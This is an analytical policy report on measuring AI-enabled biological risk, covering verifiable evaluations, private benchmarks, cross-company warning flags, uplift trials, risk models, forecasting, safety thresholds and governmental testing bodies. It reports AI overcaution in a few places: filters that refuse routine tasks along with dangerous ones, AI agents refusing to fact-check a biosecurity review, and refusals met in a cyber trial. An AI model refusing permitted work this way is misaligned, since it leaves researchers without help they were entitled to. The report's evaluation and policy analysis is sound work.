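South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated the method on small models. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights, a short code that in practice identifies them uniquely. It then runs the model on the test questions and produces a proof that a model with that hash gave each answer. Let W be the weights, H the hash function, f the model, and xᵢ and yᵢ the question and correct answer for each of N questions. The combined proof shows that the developer has some set of weights W for which:

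H(W) = h and (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ, W) = yᵢ] = v

Here h is the published hash and v is the claimed score. An auditor can check the proof without the developer's computing power. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that they meet the stated conditions. In South and colleagues' system, the proof also reveals the model's general architecture.

A developer could prove a good score with one model and then give its customers a different one. South and colleagues therefore let users challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the model with the published hash. If the developer secretly used another model for 5% of requests, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) proposes a stricter system in which the provider sends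 a proof with every answer.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computing required. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and each piece needs a separate proof. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described the computing required as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

Even a proof that took little computing to produce could not show that the questions measured anything dangerous, that the model had not seen them in training, or that the developer had tried to get its best performance. The AI safety institutes' reading test of Llama 3.1 showed how much a score can depend on the prompt. A developer that wanted its model to look less capable could therefore try ten prompts and publish only the proof of the lowest score. Registering the system configuration before the test would make this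 harder.

A proof also covers only calculations, not an expert's judgement of an answer or a beginner's success in the laboratory, so it is of no use for most uplift trials. The developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so the test would no longer be private. Biological evaluations often have to protect both the model and the test, and for now secure computing environments are better suited to that.

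### Tests that outsiders cannot read

Fourteen experts wrote the 107 tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. Wintermute and colleagues have published a pair of them and restrict access to the full set. One is a routine request that resembles antivenom research. The other is a request for help producing a protein, and the danger is apparent only from an attached file. Readers can see from the pair what kind of tasks the test contains, but they cannot check whether the hazards hidden in the other tasks are realistic or recalculate the refusal rates.

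Publishing the full test would let more people check it, but could also contaminate models' training data. Developers could also raise their scores by adjusting their filters to the test's exact wording, without getting better at recognising danger. The filters already seem to react mainly to wording. Products that refused more of the dangerous tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates. Publication could also help people with harmful aims by showing them ways to disguise a dangerous request.

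Outsiders could check more of the test without making it public. If 14 of the 107 tasks were faulty, a reviewer who examined 20 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The two published examples don't offer this assurance because the authors chose them. A trusted third party, such as an AI safety institute or a university, could examine a random sample and publish its conclusions without the tasks.

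The team that wrote the test could also place it in escrow by depositing the full version with a third party under agreed conditions. If the team published a hash of the test at the same time, others could detect any later change to the questions. The third party could test new models after the original team had moved on, and release questions that no longer distinguished between models. Developers could deposit frozen models in the same way, but they would probably be more reluctant, because the theft of an unfiltered model would do far more damage than a leaked test.

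If even a third party cannot publish the details of a test, it can still publish counts of the results. Reflection AI's counts of Beam's successes, failures, refusals and timeouts on the DNA design task disclose nothing hazardous, but they let readers calculate the success rate under any scoring rule they prefer. Readers could not calculate that rate from a statement that the model "passed" or posed "limited" risk.

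Evaluations can also produce hazardous information. To test a protein design model, a laboratory may measure which of several hundred designs work, and a developer could use those measurements to train a better model. Carter and Butchello list new experimental data among the factors that can raise a model's risk level. They report that Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science set up tiered access to some data and tools from a study of DNA screening, because this material could help people bypass the screening.

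Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports a similar proposal for biological data, which more than 100 researchers endorsed in February. The proposal would restrict a narrow band of new, sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote it, acknowledged that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose meaningful risks. Evaluators therefore have little guidance on what to withhold, and cautious ones may hold back data that would be safe to share.

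### Warning signs spread over several companies

In August 2026, RAND (2026) argued that actions that look harmless alone can form a clear warning when someone views them together. The summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* gives the example of a person who tries different AI models, approaches several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each company sees only a small, ambiguous part of this activity.

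Boko Haram militants have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, according to University of Cambridge research reported by The Irish Times. The reported uses of AI included designing explosive devices but not biological weapons. Because the group used several companies' tools, no single developer's records could have shown everything it was doing with AI.

Pooling flags can make it much easier to identify customers who intend harm. Suppose, for illustration, that two AI companies and a DNA supplier share a million customers, ten of whom intend harm, and that each organisation flags half of those ten and 1% of everyone else. Each would flag about 10,000 people, and only five of them, or about one in 2,000, would intend harm. If false alarms at the three organisations were unrelated, only about one innocent customer would receive all three flags, along with one or two of the ten.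 A person with three flags would then be more likely than not to intend harm.

In practice, false alarms would be related, because a virologist might well ask both chatbots about dangerous pathogens and order DNA that resembles theirs. If an innocent customer with one flag has a 20% chance of receiving each further flag, about 400 innocent people will receive all three. Only about one in 320 people with three flags then intends harm. That is roughly six times the proportion among people with one flag, but it justifies only a closer look. Requiring all three flags would also miss nearly nine of the ten people who intend harm.

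Pooled records would also help measure uplift. A developer that sees only a third of someone's AI use will probably underestimate how much AI helped that person. Linked records could show how often people who asked for advice about a sensitive subject later ordered materials, although they would not show what those people would have done without AI.

The organisations would first have to agree on what counts as a warning sign and how long to keep such records if they are to share them while protecting privacy. They would also need a way to recognise the same person in different records. Replacing email addresses with hashes gives little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, lets two organisations find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It cannot match someone who uses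 a different name and address with each company, so it would work best where companies verify their users' identities.

The system could also hide each match until a person had reached an agreed number of flags. Someone would then have to investigate, and anyone flagged by mistake would need a way to challenge it. Companies would have to confirm that privacy and competition law allowed the exchange. Research on uplift would usually need only totals, which carry less risk than names. RAND warns that several of its proposed measures are less effective if the United States acts alone. Even an international system would miss people who run downloaded models on their own computers, unless they also ordered DNA or other materials from a participating supplier.

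### A minimum data package for reanalysis

Other researchers can check a trial without access to everything its organisers hold, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with the conversations and notebooks from the Active Site trial. For a future trial, a minimum package would contain:

- the protocol and analysis plan, with the date of and reason for every change;
- an anonymised record for each participant, giving their group, site, prior skill, attendance, and the date and result of every attempt at each step;
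- the measurements behind each success or failure;
- notebooks and requests for materials from both groups, with the rules the researchers used to classify them;
- conversations with the AI, including images, and the comparison group's internet searches;
- the system configuration throughout the trial, with refusals, filter blocks and timeouts recorded separately;
- the scoring instructions and software, and a record of who knew which group participants were in;
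- a list of everything withheld, with the reasons and a way to request access.

The measurements would let other researchers apply a different definition of success. For example, Active Site lowered its threshold for virus production after the trial, and with the original measurements anyone could calculate how much that changed the result. A record of prior skill would let researchers report uplift by level of expertise, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Notebooks from both groups are just as important, because mistakes in the AI group are evidence against the AI only if the comparison group made fewer of them.

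The organisers could publish the protocol, the scoring rules and the list of withheld material after removing any hazardous details. Vetted researchers could use the participant records and notebooks, and a secure computing environment could hold any conversations containing hazardous information. In a small trial, a participant's degree subject and attendance might identify them even after their name is removed. Before the trial begins, trial teams should ask participants for permission to share their data, since participants may be difficult to trace later.

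A capability evaluation with private questions needs a smaller package. The evaluators could give each question a code number and publish every model's result on it, with refusals and timeouts marked. Without seeing the questions, other researchers could then recalculate the uncertainty, try different scoring rules and look for questions that every model gets wrong, which may have faulty answer keys.

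## From test results to estimates of harm

A trial can measure how often beginners succeed at a harmless task. To estimate harm, analysts also need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how likely they would be to complete every other step, and how much damage they would do. The 2026 review by Turner, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Virginia, is mainly about the gap between test results and real-world risk. It draws on hundreds of papers about benchmarks, uplift trials, DNA screening and developers' safety policies, and had not been peer reviewed when he announced it in September.

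The usual way to bridge the distance is a simple multiplication. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm per year from one route to an attack as:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Analysts calculate this with the AI (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0), and add up the differences over all routes:

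added harm = Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀)

AI could change any of the three factors, but an uplift trial provides evidence only about P, and usually only about part of it. If a model doubled the chance of success and also increased the number of people who try by 50%, expected harm would triple, but even a perfect trial would detect only the doubling.

Harm also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-assisted harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public online service, lower if the developer vets users, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the model. In their calculations for cyber-attacks, this factor had the weakest evidence.

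### Skills that help with several steps

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so analysts calculate P by multiplying the chance of passing the first step by the chance that those who passed it also pass the second, and so on. The formula is exact, but analysts can easily misuse it by plugging in success rates from separate tests of different people.

Imagine 100 people who attempt a project with two steps, A and B. Ten of them can pass A and five can pass B. An AI tool doubles the number who can pass A, from 10 to 20, and has no effect on B. The result depends on who the five are:

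| Who can pass step B | Successes without AI | Successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passing B is unrelated to passing A | 0.5 (expected) | 1 (expected) |
| All five can already pass A | 5 | 5 |
| None of the five can pass A alone, but all can with AI | 0 | 5 |

In the second case, the tool gets ten more people past step A, but all ten fail at step B. An analyst who knew only that half of the people who passed A without the tool also passed B might apply that rate to the new total and predict ten successes, twice the number of people who can pass B.

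People who are good at one step are often good at the next, because patience, money and general ability help with both. In the Active Site trial, far more beginners completed all three core tasks than one would expect from the separate success rates. In the extreme case where everyone who can pass the hardest step can also pass the others, the overall success rate equals the rate for the hardest step, and AI that makes any other step easier adds no successes.

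Researchers can find out how closely the steps are related only if the same people attempt all of them. This is another reason to give people who fail step A a ready-made starting point for step B.

The same issue affects arguments about tools that help a little in many places. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) judges that ESM3, a protein model, could make four of the seven steps in a standard description of an attack easier. It cites Sandberg and Nelson (2020) against the view that a tool matters only if it changes the outcome by itself. They showed mathematically that easing several steps raises the chance of success by effectively shortening the chain. If the steps were independent and a tool doubled the chance of passing each of four, the chance of overall success would rise sixteenfold. But if success at all seven steps depended on the same ability,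 the tool would make no difference unless the hardest step was among the four. The judgement about which steps ESM3 eases was also subjective, so it cannot establish how large the effect would be.

### What the record of attacks can support

If biological attacks were common, analysts could skip the chain of steps and compare the number of attacks before and after AI became available. They are far too rare for that. Suppose the true rate of attacks were 1% a year without AI and 2% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the simple formula for counts of rare events (the Poisson formula) gives the years of observation needed at each rate:

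T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

With λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.02, T is about 2,350 years. Analysts would learn little from eighty years without an attack, since the chance of that happening is 45% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher one.

Failed and abandoned attempts are more common than attacks, so counting them would reveal a change in the rate sooner. If AI raised the number of attempts from one every two years to one a year, analysts would still need about 47 years of data at each rate to detect the increase. They would also have to assume that the police find and disclose the same share of attempts throughout. Public records, for example, show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century. But in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) reports that some specialists put the true number of people who intend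 to use it at more than ten a year, over 30 times the recorded rate.

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), collected the available records of past cases. One database lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. About two of the cases he considered involved science graduates who might have tried to cause an epidemic if they had been able to. In another count, individuals tried to obtain a biological weapon 48 times and succeeded ten times, although such lists probably miss many failures.

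Two cases come up often. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, but it failed several times to produce biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin. Investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a professional anthrax researcher, of sending the anthrax letters that killed people in the United States in 2001.

These cases suggest that few people try and that money cannot always make up for missing skill, so it is reasonable to worry about a tool that supplies skill. But we can learn little from them about how much such a tool would change, because they happened before capable AI existed. The record also contains no example of the event that most risk models are about, because no terrorist has deliberately caused an epidemic.

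### A model of one threat

In late 2024 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* could find no detailed model of how better access to information would lead to actual harm. Righetti built one the following year for a single threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five people tries to cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. His model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money;
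- the share who could do the technical work;
- the share of those who could get through the remaining stages without failing or getting caught;
- the share who would try in a given year;
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

He estimated the factors separately for laboratory biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. He then imagined an AI system that, in a trial, raised the share of science graduates who could complete a difficult virology project by 10 percentage points. The system also helped them write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rated satisfactory. No published trial has found an increase in project completion close to that size, so the right-hand column below describes a possible future in which no new safeguards have been added.

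| Righetti's median estimate (90% range) | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People with the ability | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Deaths per year, averaged over time | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack. He assumes that about 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates would attempt one each year, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates. In the AI scenario he doubles the rate for graduates, since a better chance of success might tempt more of them.

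The estimate also depends on skills shared between steps. Righetti assumed that people who could do the technical work would do better than average in the remaining stages, because they would be unusually able. That reasoning is weaker once AI helps less able people do the technical work. He supposed that AI would also help them in the remaining stages, by about enough to compensate, and left the rate unchanged. This is plausible, but he had no data on it. If the two effects do not cancel, his estimate is wrong by the same proportion as the rate.

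A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result depends on it. When Righetti raised only the graduates' technical success rate, from 1% to 10%, deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share who would try, to one in a million, deaths stayed below 33,000. When he changed both, deaths exceeded 100,000. An uplift trial measures the technical success rate, but no trial can measure the share who would try, for which Righetti had some of his weakest evidence. He thinks governments with private information could improve on that evidence.

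The severity estimate depends heavily on extreme events. Most of the sources compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

The headline figure of 14,000 deaths is the median of many simulated results, but a few of those results are enormous, so the mean is much higher. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, which is common when uncertain factors are multiplied together, the mean is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year. A government comparing efforts to reduce this risk with other ways to save lives would normally want the mean.

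### How to ask experts

Where data are missing, risk models rely on expert judgement. Structured elicitation collects that judgement with fewer avoidable errors. The organisers define the event and the year precisely, ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess, and show everyone the others' reasons. The experts can then revise their answers before the organisers combine them.

Righetti had six subject experts and five superforecasters review his model in this way. Their median estimates were slightly lower than his, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% in the AI scenario. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. For some factors, individual reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

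A larger survey avoided this problem. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The forecasts were for 2028, and participants considered 13 possible AI capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert forecast was 0.3% at baseline, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

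Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. A later survey suggests that experts have not raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5% as a result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the Active Site trial, months after o3's result. The respondents' median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%.

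The two panels were different, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But it shows that a forecast of the risk if AI gains an ability may not predict what forecasters will say once AI has it. People in the first survey may have taken a high VCT score as a sign that AI would be more capable in general. Or forecasters may have come to think less of the test after a model passed it and nothing happened. Evaluators who base a policy on conditional forecasts should repeat the survey when the condition is met.

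#### Checking and combining the forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check this directly for rare catastrophes. If the risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 97% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and if it is 1.5% a year, the chance is still 86%. Researchers therefore test forecasters on related questions that will soon have answers.

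The Active Site trial was such a test. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks. The median virologist had predicted 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were much closer, predicting 8% and 16%, though the groups of forecasters were small. Among the 15 people whose predictions were most accurate overall, the median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak was 0.18%, somewhat below the 0.3% for all the forecasters.

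After learning the results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial surprised most of the forecasters, but this small change was sensible because the trial concerned only part of one factor. Success in predicting a laboratory trial is also weak evidence that someone can judge the motives of terrorists.

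Organisers also have to choose how to combine the forecasts. In the first round, the middle half of the 77 forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. If three people forecast 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the ordinary average is 0.44%, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean, which averages the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, is 0.11%. An analyst who chose the method after seeing the forecasts could change the risk estimate about fourfold. Organisers should choose the method beforehand and publish the individual forecasts, because a single combined number would not show how little the forecasters agreed.

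These surveys are most useful for translating a trial result into a change in risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely an outbreak would be if a repeat trial found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. So forecasters expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, presumably because other obstacles would remain. The forecasts covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, which may also explain part of the gap, because helping beginners with harmful aims would do little to change the accident rate.

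### Motives, deterrence and defence

All these estimates depend on how AI would change people's behaviour, which laboratory trials don't measure. People who believe AI gives them a real chance of success may be more willing to try, and publicity about the danger could inspire others. However, Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not appear to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

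AI companies that verify users' identities and monitor their conversations could catch someone planning an attack, which may also deter some cautious attackers from using their products. A downloaded model would not have this effect. Nobody seems to have measured how many people monitoring deters, so risk models usually leave it out, which makes closely monitored services look somewhat more dangerous than they are.

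Attackers can also switch between weapons. Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on a biological attack, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year, plausibly because easier weapons exist. A chatbot that kept them working could therefore divert some from bombs or guns to a project that would probably fail. This could save lives. If 100 people each gave up an attack that would have killed five, 500 people would survive. But an epidemic of the size Righetti assumes would kill 2.5 million, so even a 1 in 5,000 chance that one of the 100 caused it would cancel the benefit.

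The strongest argument that current estimates are too high is that AI may also improve defence. It may help to detect outbreaks earlier and to develop vaccines and treatments faster, which would reduce the severity, h. Detection has room to improve, since health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. Suppose AI increased attempts by 20% and the success rate by 50%. Expected harm would rise by 80% if nothing else changed, and defences would have to reduce the severity of each attack by 44% to offset the increase.

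Attack and defence also work on different timescales. Someone can misuse a model on the day of its release, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. AI could therefore increase the risk for some years and reduce it later. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) analyses forecasts that show this pattern for technology in general. Specialists expected the annual risk of a genetically engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity to nearly double after 2030, and both they and superforecasters expected it to decline after 2050.

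How much of the defensive benefit to count depends on the decision the estimate will inform. A government considering whether to support AI in biology should count all of it, including lives saved in natural epidemics. A developer considering a filter for one model should count only the useful work that the filter would block. Turner encountered this kind of loss when he tried to have AI agents check the facts in his review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and he eventually did the work by hand.

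Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast of the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult virology project. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would prevent nearly 90% of the increase while leaving the models available for research.

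### Thresholds in place of a risk estimate

Many specialists doubt that anyone should put numbers on this risk. They argue that the inputs are guesses, and that multiplying six guesses produces a figure that only looks like a measurement. Anterola and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after trying to do so. They could calculate illustrative figures for cyber-attacks, where crime surveys and realistic tests provide some data, but found the evidence on biology too limited to support a number.

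Righetti replies that decision-makers have to act anyway, and that an explicit model at least shows them which assumptions they disagree about. His figures also suggest that some decisions do not require an accurate estimate. Using an official American value for preventing a death, he puts the added harm in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. A safeguard that prevented 1% of it would be worth $1 billion a year, or $100 million if his estimate were ten times too high. A cheap filter could be justified in either case, but withholding an AI model that many scientists need could be justified only if the larger estimates were right. The uncertainty therefore matters a great deal for that decision.

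The alternative is an if–then threshold, which participants in the Paris workshop favoured. Most large developers already have such thresholds. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of 12 companies' safety policies, in which nine set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting its development.

Companies have often acted because they could not rule out a danger. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on that basis in May 2025. Two months later, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. According to Zhang,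 the company warned that clearly ruling out its next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". Anthropic has since judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not cross that threshold.

A threshold contains a hidden risk estimate. A company that sets its limit at a 10-point rise in beginners' success, rather than 2 or 30 points, has assumed something about how many people would misuse the model and how much harm they would do. But the company needs to make that judgement only once, when it writes the rule, and it can do so before it has a finished model and a commercial reason to prefer one answer. Righetti's model, which links a trial result to a number of deaths, could help with this judgement.

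Linking test results to harm still requires a definition of unacceptable harm. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti argues that his AI scenario meets this definition because it adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years with no deaths and a very few with millions, but the definition could equally refer to a single event. If so, the relevant number is the probability of such an event, and OpenAI also has to say what probability it would accept. California and New York set a much lower threshold for the catastrophic risks that developers must address, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

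A threshold also stops being useful when every new model crosses it. If a model crosses the threshold whenever its developer cannot rule out a danger, and no available test can do so, all future models will require the same safeguards, however different their risks. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. His claim is too strong for weak models but fairly accurate for the strongest ones.

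Better tests could restore some of the information. Ellison and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model, and found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically linked to real-world risk. A developer could set its next threshold on those tasks and require a laboratory trial when a model crosses it. The developer would then run these more expensive trials only when the tests no longer gave a clear answer.

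The remaining objection is that companies write these rules for themselves. Zhang describes the rules' effectiveness as largely untested, and it is unclear whether a company would keep to them under commercial pressure. Companies can also remove a category of risk from their policies. Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy postponed setting a limit for cyber-attacks, and that the February 2026 version dropped the category without setting one. They propose a minimum threshold for all companies, measured in a shared way that outsiders could audit. For biology, they could list the evidence such a threshold would need, but could not say where it should be.

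## Running and governing a joint programme

Companies will be the only judges of their own models unless someone else runs the tests. Only the European Union's AI Office has the legal power to make developers provide access to their models, and other testing bodies depend on developers' cooperation. The AI Office buys biological evaluations from contractors.

| Body | Power over developers | Access to models | Laboratory work on uplift | Publication |
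|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government centre (CAISSI) | None | Before release, often with reduced safeguards | Can work with national laboratories | Issues guidance; has reportedly stopped publishing research |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | None | Before release, if companies and the US government allow it | Runs its own studies | Summary reports; some studies stay internal |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and access, backed by fines | On request | Buys evaluations from contractors | Must protect companies' confidential information |
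| Frontier Model Forum | None | Through its member companies | Helps pay for studies | Briefs and reports |
| SecureBio | None | Through work with developers | Mostly computer-based tests | Papers; many test questions stay private |
| Active Site | None | Models without safety classifiers in its 2025 trial | Ran the largest published trial | Full trial report |

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that refuse access. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are for investigations, so they might not cover a routine research trial.

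This autumn, the US government renamed its Center for AI Standards and Innovation the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biological ones, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also support testing in classified settings. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

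The centre is small, however, and its independence is in doubt. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The 636-person laboratory trial described earlier would cost about four-fifths of the centre's annual budget. The centre had no permanent director, and two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House. It had also stopped publishing its research, although NIST still lists new guidance under the centre's new name. More changes may follow, because a White House task force whose remit includes biosecurity has 120 days from October to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

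AISI has more money and has run laboratory studies. In December 2025 it reported that non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virus reconstruction task as those using the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that in AISI's internal studies, novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This sounds more worrying than Active Site's result, but outsiders cannot work out why the results differ while the studies remain internal.

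Britain's access to American models is also insecure. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The next month Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

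AISI cannot compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's approach. A law granting this power would help if a company were reluctant, but might not if the US government had told the company to refuse. A joint programme should therefore get both the developer and its government to commit to maintaining access until a trial ends.

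### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab may seem a suitable place to run uplift trials. The government announced it in October 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in company commitments. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support, according to the government text republished by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) explains that the credits pay for use of the companies' own models.

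The laboratory will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports a further aim of ensuring that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. None of these aims makes the laboratory responsible for measuring uplift, but it could later help with trials because it will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee and close links to Britain's public health and defence laboratories. Model credits would cover little of the cost of a laboratory trial, since most of the money goes on staff, equipment and participants.

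The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a more likely sponsor because it already measures risk. The same funding package gave it an extra £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The 636-person trial would cost about £6 million, or 5% of that sum. AISI is also building up its biological expertise. In September it was recruiting a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*.

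### Two ways governments have shared the work

AISI has already commissioned a large uplift trial from an outside institute, RAND, though on cyberattacks. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI had mostly insignificant effects on whether participants completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants.

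A government body commissioned the cyber trial, and separate researchers carried it out and published it after peer review. A biological programme could do the same, although it would also need laboratories and biosafety approval. It should avoid the refusals that half of the participants with AI met in the cyber trial, which a government sponsor could do by asking developers for unfiltered versions of their models.

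Under a joint research agreement in the United States, the government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale AI built DualChem, a test of 600 questions, and has used it to evaluate about 30 models. Scale's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions. But this first test took 20 months to publish after the partnership was announced. Scale also sells data and evaluations to AI developers, a conflict of interest that a programme using such a contractor would have to manage.

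### Questions, money and publication

The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advised the US centre to start with the worst outcomes, identify the AI capabilities that could contribute to them, and then design evaluations. In a joint programme, government threat specialists could propose the steps that matter, and biologists could turn them into safe tasks. Developers should be able to point out technical mistakes but not vote on the selection, since they would benefit from choosing tasks where AI gives little help.

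Governments have interests that could affect which questions a joint programme studies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, has to evaluate dangers while also protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The panel that chooses the questions should therefore include people from several countries and publish the reasons for its choices, unless those reasons are secret.

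Funding can also influence what evaluators are willing to report. Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio combines a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving with grants from the Frontier Model Forum, licence fees from AI developers, and government contracts in the United States and the EU. This mix makes it less dependent on any one funder, but some of the companies whose models it tests are still its customers. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

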